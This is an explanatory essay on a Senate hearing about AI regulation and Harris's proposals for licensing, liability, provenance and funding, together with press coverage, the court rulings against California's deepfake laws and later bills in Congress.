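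Harris contrasted the companies' lobbyists with their chief executives, almost all of whom, he said, had called for regulation. He suggested that the two groups were perhaps not talking to each other. Blumenthal had offered a simpler explanation in his opening remarks, that companies say they favour regulation, "just not that regulation". An executive can sincerely want national rules that also bind competitors and still send lobbyists to fight a particular licence requirement or a new right to sue. So even if Congress takes the chief executives at their word, as Harris recommended, it learns very little about which bill they would accept.

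Companies would have less reason to lobby over the word "shall" if they saw a promise and a law as equivalent. But a company that intends to do the work might still resist the word because it fears lawsuits over minor mistakes. And if lobbyists are as effective as Harris said, Congress could spend years on a binding law and end up with one that is nearly voluntary.

### Evaluators inside the companies

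Two voluntary arrangements from autumn 2026 go further than anything Harris discussed. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October) that it had given six staff from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, access similar to its own employees'. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November) that it had made agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The four organisations publish independently within an agreed scope, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

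Mitchell had suggested something similar at the hearing: government staff could work inside companies under confidentiality agreements and "lift the hood". Wang and colleagues and the Brennan Center both had to rely on what companies chose to say about themselves, and the new arrangements could fix part of that problem. Anthropic compared the METR staff to the examiners who work inside banks. But bank examiners answer to a regulator, and a bank can't choose which regulator to let in or remove anything from the regulator's findings.

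## What did he ask Congress to do, and how was the testimony received?

Harris asked Congress to license AI companies, make them liable for the harm their products cause, and require provenance data that is hard to remove. He also asked it to give the US AI Safety Institute more money and not to exempt open-weights models. The senators were mostly friendly, but reporters paid more attention to the witnesses from OpenAI. A federal judge has since struck down both California laws that Harris had held up as examples to follow.

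Harris told Senator Dick Durbin, the Illinois Democrat who chaired the full Judiciary Committee, that he would have recommended licensing, liability and provenance even if he had never read the Blumenthal–Hawley framework. Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, asked the hardest questions and kept returning to what good each measure would do. In Hendrix's transcript, Harris explains clearly how provenance works but is much vaguer about licences.

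### Licensing

Harris compared AI to law and medicine, where people who break their profession's code can lose the right to practise. Kennedy asked what the code for AI would contain. Harris replied that developers should design systems that can't harm people, don't discriminate and don't give incorrect advice that hurts someone. A regulator would need tests to judge whether a system meets these aims. A medical chatbot that helps thousands of people will sometimes give one of them bad advice, so somebody has to decide what error rate is acceptable.

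The comparison also blurred who would hold the licence. Doctors are licensed as individuals, while Blumenthal and Hawley wanted to license companies. When Kennedy asked whether the government would need an agency to enforce the code, Harris mentioned Chinmayi Sharma, a Fordham University law professor who has proposed a malpractice regime for AI engineers, which is a different policy. Kennedy moved on without a direct answer, though the government would have needed an agency under the framework. The Princeton observer who wrote CITP's account listed licences for individual engineers among the panel's suggestions.

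Harris also didn't explain what a licence adds to an ordinary law against the same conduct. The best answer is probably that a regulator can withhold a licence before a product reaches the public. Saunders came closer to describing how this might work. He suggested publishing the rules well in advance, testing systems for dangerous capabilities, and adding requirements only when a system has them.

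Mitchell wanted the government to set goals, such as privacy or statistical fairness, and require developers to show they have met them, without dictating how they build their systems. She said that if a law banned a model from inferring gender, its developer might be unable to certify that the model doesn't discriminate by gender. Her point and Saunders's would put more into a licence than Harris's code did.

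Harris was more persuasive about why licensing should be federal. He said California had a budget deficit and far smaller agencies than the federal government, so its legislators struggled to pass anything expensive. Enforcement might also cost California more than other states because so much of the industry is there.

### Liability

Kennedy asked why existing contract and tort law were not enough. (Tort law decides when someone who causes harm must pay for it.) Harris let Toner answer, and she said it was very unclear how the law should divide responsibility among the companies behind an AI product.

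Suppose one company develops a model, a second uses it to build a chatbot that gives advice on debt, and a bank offers the chatbot to its customers. If a customer follows bad advice and loses money, each company can blame the other two. Toner said the nearest precedent was software security, where many tort experts think liability has not worked especially well. The law Kennedy asked about exists, but nobody can predict how courts will apply it to AI, and that uncertainty weakens a company's incentive to take care.

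Toner later said that when new rules made banks pay for the fraudulent use of credit cards, the banks developed better card security. This example of liability working supports Harris's proposal, although a bank can see each fraud and what it cost, while a rejected job applicant may never learn that a biased AI system was responsible.

Harris discussed liability from the companies' point of view. Without clear rules, he said, they would face decades-old laws, tort claims and different statutes in many states. The argument was slightly awkward because he had helped write two state bills, and a new liability law would also bring lawsuits. A federal standard could make the outcome of those lawsuits easier to predict, but only if Congress decided which company pays and whether a victim must prove carelessness. Harris didn't say how he would settle either question.

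Harris made clear that he wanted companies held accountable as well as their users. Two days after the hearing, Axios (2024) reported on the DEFIANCE Act, a bill on sexual deepfakes that had passed the Senate that summer and would give victims up to 10 years to sue. Harris told Axios that the companies producing and hosting such material "appear to have faced no legal consequences".

### Provenance

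Kennedy summed up provenance as notice and asked Harris to explain its different forms. Harris started with bots that disclose what they are. He then said anyone can crop a visible label out of a picture, while a hidden watermark, such as a pattern of pixels, is much harder to remove. Companies already use digital fingerprints, unique identifiers for pieces of content, to track child abuse images and terrorist material.

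Kennedy asked what good a hidden watermark does for a consumer. Harris answered that it lasts longer, but this was incomplete because people can't see a hidden watermark. A social network or a phone would have to check for it and show a label, so Congress would need to place duties on those companies as well as on AI developers. Harris named Google DeepMind's SynthID when asked whether any company was already giving proper notice. He said it looked good but that he hadn't tested it. Mitchell said invisible watermarking was still an open research question.

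Provenance also addresses some of Harris's concerns better than others. It could help a voter who hears a fake recording of a candidate, but it would do little for a teenager whose classmates share a fake nude image of her, since they may know it's fake.

### Money and staff

Durbin wondered whether the government could regulate an industry it didn't understand. Harris recalled the troubled launch of healthcare.gov, the federal health insurance website, which showed how hard it was for the government to hire people for large technology projects. Agencies can now pay some specialists more, he said, but they still depend on people who have already made their money in industry and plan to go back. He wanted higher pay and "a lot more money" for the AI Safety Institute but didn't suggest an amount.

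Mitchell agreed that pay was a problem when big technology companies were offering million-dollar packages. Toner thought salaries were only part of it. She knew several people who wanted to work for the government but found the hiring process impossible, and she said recruits then had to use very old devices. If she was right, doubling the institute's budget might still leave many of its jobs empty.

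### Open weights

Harris warned the senators that companies had pushed hard for the European Union to exempt open-source AI from its AI Act, and that Congress should expect the same requests. The final EU law includes a partial exemption that doesn't cover the most powerful models. Harris opposed any exemption, arguing that a developer can never get a model back after releasing its weights, even if the model turns out to produce child abuse images. He called such models "unsecured", which presupposes part of his argument.

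Mitchell, who worked on this subject at Hugging Face, described openness as a matter of degree. A developer can publish a model for everyone, keep it entirely private, or choose something in between. Hugging Face, for example, can require people to give personal information or show a training certificate before they download a model.

Such a gate discourages casual misuse and leaves a record of who has the model. But anyone who gets through it can post a copy elsewhere, so it doesn't solve the problem Harris was describing. Open weights also undermine his provenance proposal, because people who run a model on their own computers can often turn off watermarking.

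Harris did not discuss the benefits of open weights, such as letting outside researchers examine a model without its developer's permission. He also did not say what a small research group would have to do before publishing a model. However, the framework would cover only sophisticated general-purpose models and high-risk uses, so many small open models would fall outside it.

The two witnesses disagreed less than it might seem. Mitchell never asked for an exemption, and Congress could apply the same law to every model while setting stricter duties for riskier ones. Altman had come closer to asking for special treatment. According to Leach, he said at the first hearing that new laws should not stop innovation by small companies, researchers and open-source models.

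### Bias and extinction

Near the end, Blumenthal asked the witnesses when AI would match human intelligence. Harris said the answer might not matter much to the senators. He had attended conferences held by Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist, with hundreds of people who had devoted their careers to stopping AI from wiping out humanity. He found it hard to decide whether they were right, but he found almost no disagreement about policy. They also wanted liability, licensing and registration, and many wanted provenance.

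If this is true, legislators could act without first settling a scientific argument. Harris's evidence was his impression of a few events with one host. The panel is another small sample, and its witnesses agreed less closely. Toner's six proposals included clearer liability and more transparency, but not licences for AI developers. Saunders supported an independent oversight body and testing by outsiders before and after release. Mitchell doubted that companies should pursue human-level AI at all, and preferred systems built for specific tasks.

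They could probably all have supported a law requiring outside testing. They might then have argued about what to test for, since a regulator can't learn from a test for racial bias in hiring whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon. An agency with a limited budget would have to choose how much of each kind of testing to do.

### The senators and the press

Blumenthal took the cuts to safety teams as proof that the public couldn't rely on companies' assurances. Harris's testimony supported a view Blumenthal had already expressed in his opening remarks, when he said "don't trust big tech." Durbin was just as receptive. When Harris referred him to the framework, Durbin replied, "I was hoping you would say that." Hawley put all his questions to Toner.

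Senator Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, wanted support for two bills on election deepfakes, one banning some of them and the other requiring labels. Harris praised her work and described fakes that might show election officials or tampering with voting equipment. Klobuchar already had enough arguments for the bills. Both had passed the Rules Committee, and she blamed Mitch McConnell, the Senate Republican leader, for holding them up.

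Harris's exchange with Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, produced some of the better evidence for binding law, because Meta seems to have treated people differently depending on the law where they lived. Blackburn asked about Meta's plan to train AI on British users' public posts. Toner believed that Meta was already doing this in the United States and had held off in Britain because of privacy law there. Harris said he had looked for an opt-out setting and couldn't find one, because Meta didn't offer it to Americans. He hoped for progress on a federal privacy bill, apparently the American Privacy Rights Act, whose name is garbled in the transcript.

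Reporters were more interested in OpenAI than in Harris's testimony. Broadband Breakfast's *Senate Subcommittee Hears Testimony on Risks of AI Management* (2024) led with Saunders's account of security weaknesses that would have let him steal the company's best models. The Decoder's *AGI system could be built in as little as three years* also led with Saunders, and gave Harris one short paragraph about shrinking safety teams and self-regulation. The headline of The Hill's *Former Google, OpenAI employees testify before Senate on AI regulation* left out Meta, perhaps because the Senate's witness list also omitted it.

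The Transparency Coalition, an advocacy group that wants AI legislation, covered Harris first in its report, *Former OpenAI, Meta, Google officials urge Congress to adopt AI safety* (2024). The report focused on his arguments that clear rules help innovation and that lobbyists try to kill every bill. It quoted him in tidier sentences than those in the transcript and changed his "states with many different laws" to 50 laws in 50 states.

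CITP's account focused more on whistleblower protection, research and independent oversight. It also credited Harris with the credit card example, which the transcript attributes to Toner. Whistleblower Network News' *Need for Whistleblower Protections in Artificial Intelligence Industry* (2024) also focused mainly on whistleblower protection. When Blumenthal raised the subject at the hearing, the other three witnesses answered but Harris did not.

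CITP, the Transparency Coalition and The Decoder did not report any reply from Meta. The testimony has also received little scholarly attention. Leach lists Harris as a witness in her study of the hearings but does not quote his testimony.

### The California laws in court

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed both of Harris's bills, AB 2655 and AB 2839, in September 2024. *September 2024 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Tolentino and colleagues, 2024) reports that the creator of a deceptive AI video of Vice President Kamala Harris, which Elon Musk had promoted, quickly challenged the laws in court.

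At the hearing, Harris described the two bills together as a way to make platforms remove election deepfakes, but they worked differently. According to Ballotpedia's *AI deepfake policy in California*, AB 2655 required large platforms to block or label deceptive content around elections and to let Californians report anything the platforms missed, and it allowed candidates and officials to seek a court order against a platform that didn't comply.

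AB 2839 allowed lawsuits against the people who shared the content. It let satirists post deepfakes if they labelled them (Bloomberg Government, *California Parody Labels Law Nixed Because They ‘Kill the Joke’*, 2025) and covered the 120 days before an election (The Washington Times, 2025).

Judge John Mendez struck down AB 2655 on 5 August 2025. X, Musk's social network, had joined the challenge by then, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk-Challenged California Anti-Deepfake Law Struck by Judge* (2025). Daily Journal's *Federal judge strikes down California deepfake law* (2025) reported that Mendez ruled that Section 230, the federal law that shields platforms from liability, overrode all of AB 2655. He declined to decide whether the statute also violated free speech.

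On 29 August Judge Mendez permanently blocked AB 2839, this time on free speech grounds. In *Kohls v. Bonta*, Mendez (2025) ruled for plaintiffs including Christopher Kohls, who made the video, and The Babylon Bee, a satire site. He found that the law censored and compelled speech, and that California could have protected its elections in a less restrictive way. He accepted that deepfakes were a serious concern and called the law "well intentioned but constitutionally infirm", according to MLex's *California law prohibiting deceptive election communications enjoined by US judge* (2025). Both rulings came from a district court, so higher courts can reverse them.

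The reasons matter because Harris had offered the bills as a model for federal law. Congress wrote Section 230 and can change it, so a federal version of AB 2655 could avoid the conflict with Section 230 that defeated the state's version, though it might still violate the First Amendment, which Congress can't override by statute. Klobuchar told Harris that her proposed ban couldn't cover satire, but she hoped labels would help viewers who were confused by it. If her labelling bill covered satire, it would probably face the same objection that defeated AB 2839.

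### Congress since the hearing

When Harris testified, Congress had more than 120 AI bills before it and none had made much progress, according to the Transparency Coalition. State legislators had introduced 678 that year and enacted 80. Six days before the hearing, a House committee had approved nine AI bills, Lau and colleagues reported. One would have created a federal centre to evaluate the safety and reliability of AI systems, much like the institute Harris wanted funded. The others covered subjects such as research, education and technical guidance, and none would have licensed developers or made them liable.

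In 2025, senators turned several ideas from the hearing into bills. Hawley and Blumenthal's Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act would bar companies from releasing the most advanced systems unless they took part in a federal testing programme, a requirement close to licensing. Durbin and Hawley's AI LEAD Act would let people sue AI developers under product liability law. Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act would protect employees who report serious dangers even if the company has broken no law. Toner had pointed out at the hearing that such employees lacked protection. Hawley and Blumenthal had favoured oversight and liability for a year before they heard Harris, so their bills are not evidence that he changed their minds.

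In June 2025, the Trump administration renamed the AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In November 2026, the Center for Data Innovation's *Congress Has Two Very Different Bipartisan Paths on AI* urged Congress to support the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, which appears to be its latest successor. Daniel Castro, who wrote the piece, also wanted more federal money for AI safety research, so an advocate was still seeking part of what Harris had requested two years earlier.

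Castro, whose think tank favours faster adoption of AI, saw two possible coalitions in Congress. Progressive Democrats and populist Republicans might support pauses in AI development, bans on new data centres and broad regulation of model safety. More pragmatic members of both parties might combine lighter safeguards with public investment. Castro warned that the first agenda could hold back American companies. Harris's proposals fall between the two. He never asked for a pause, but his licences would let a regulator keep a product off the market.
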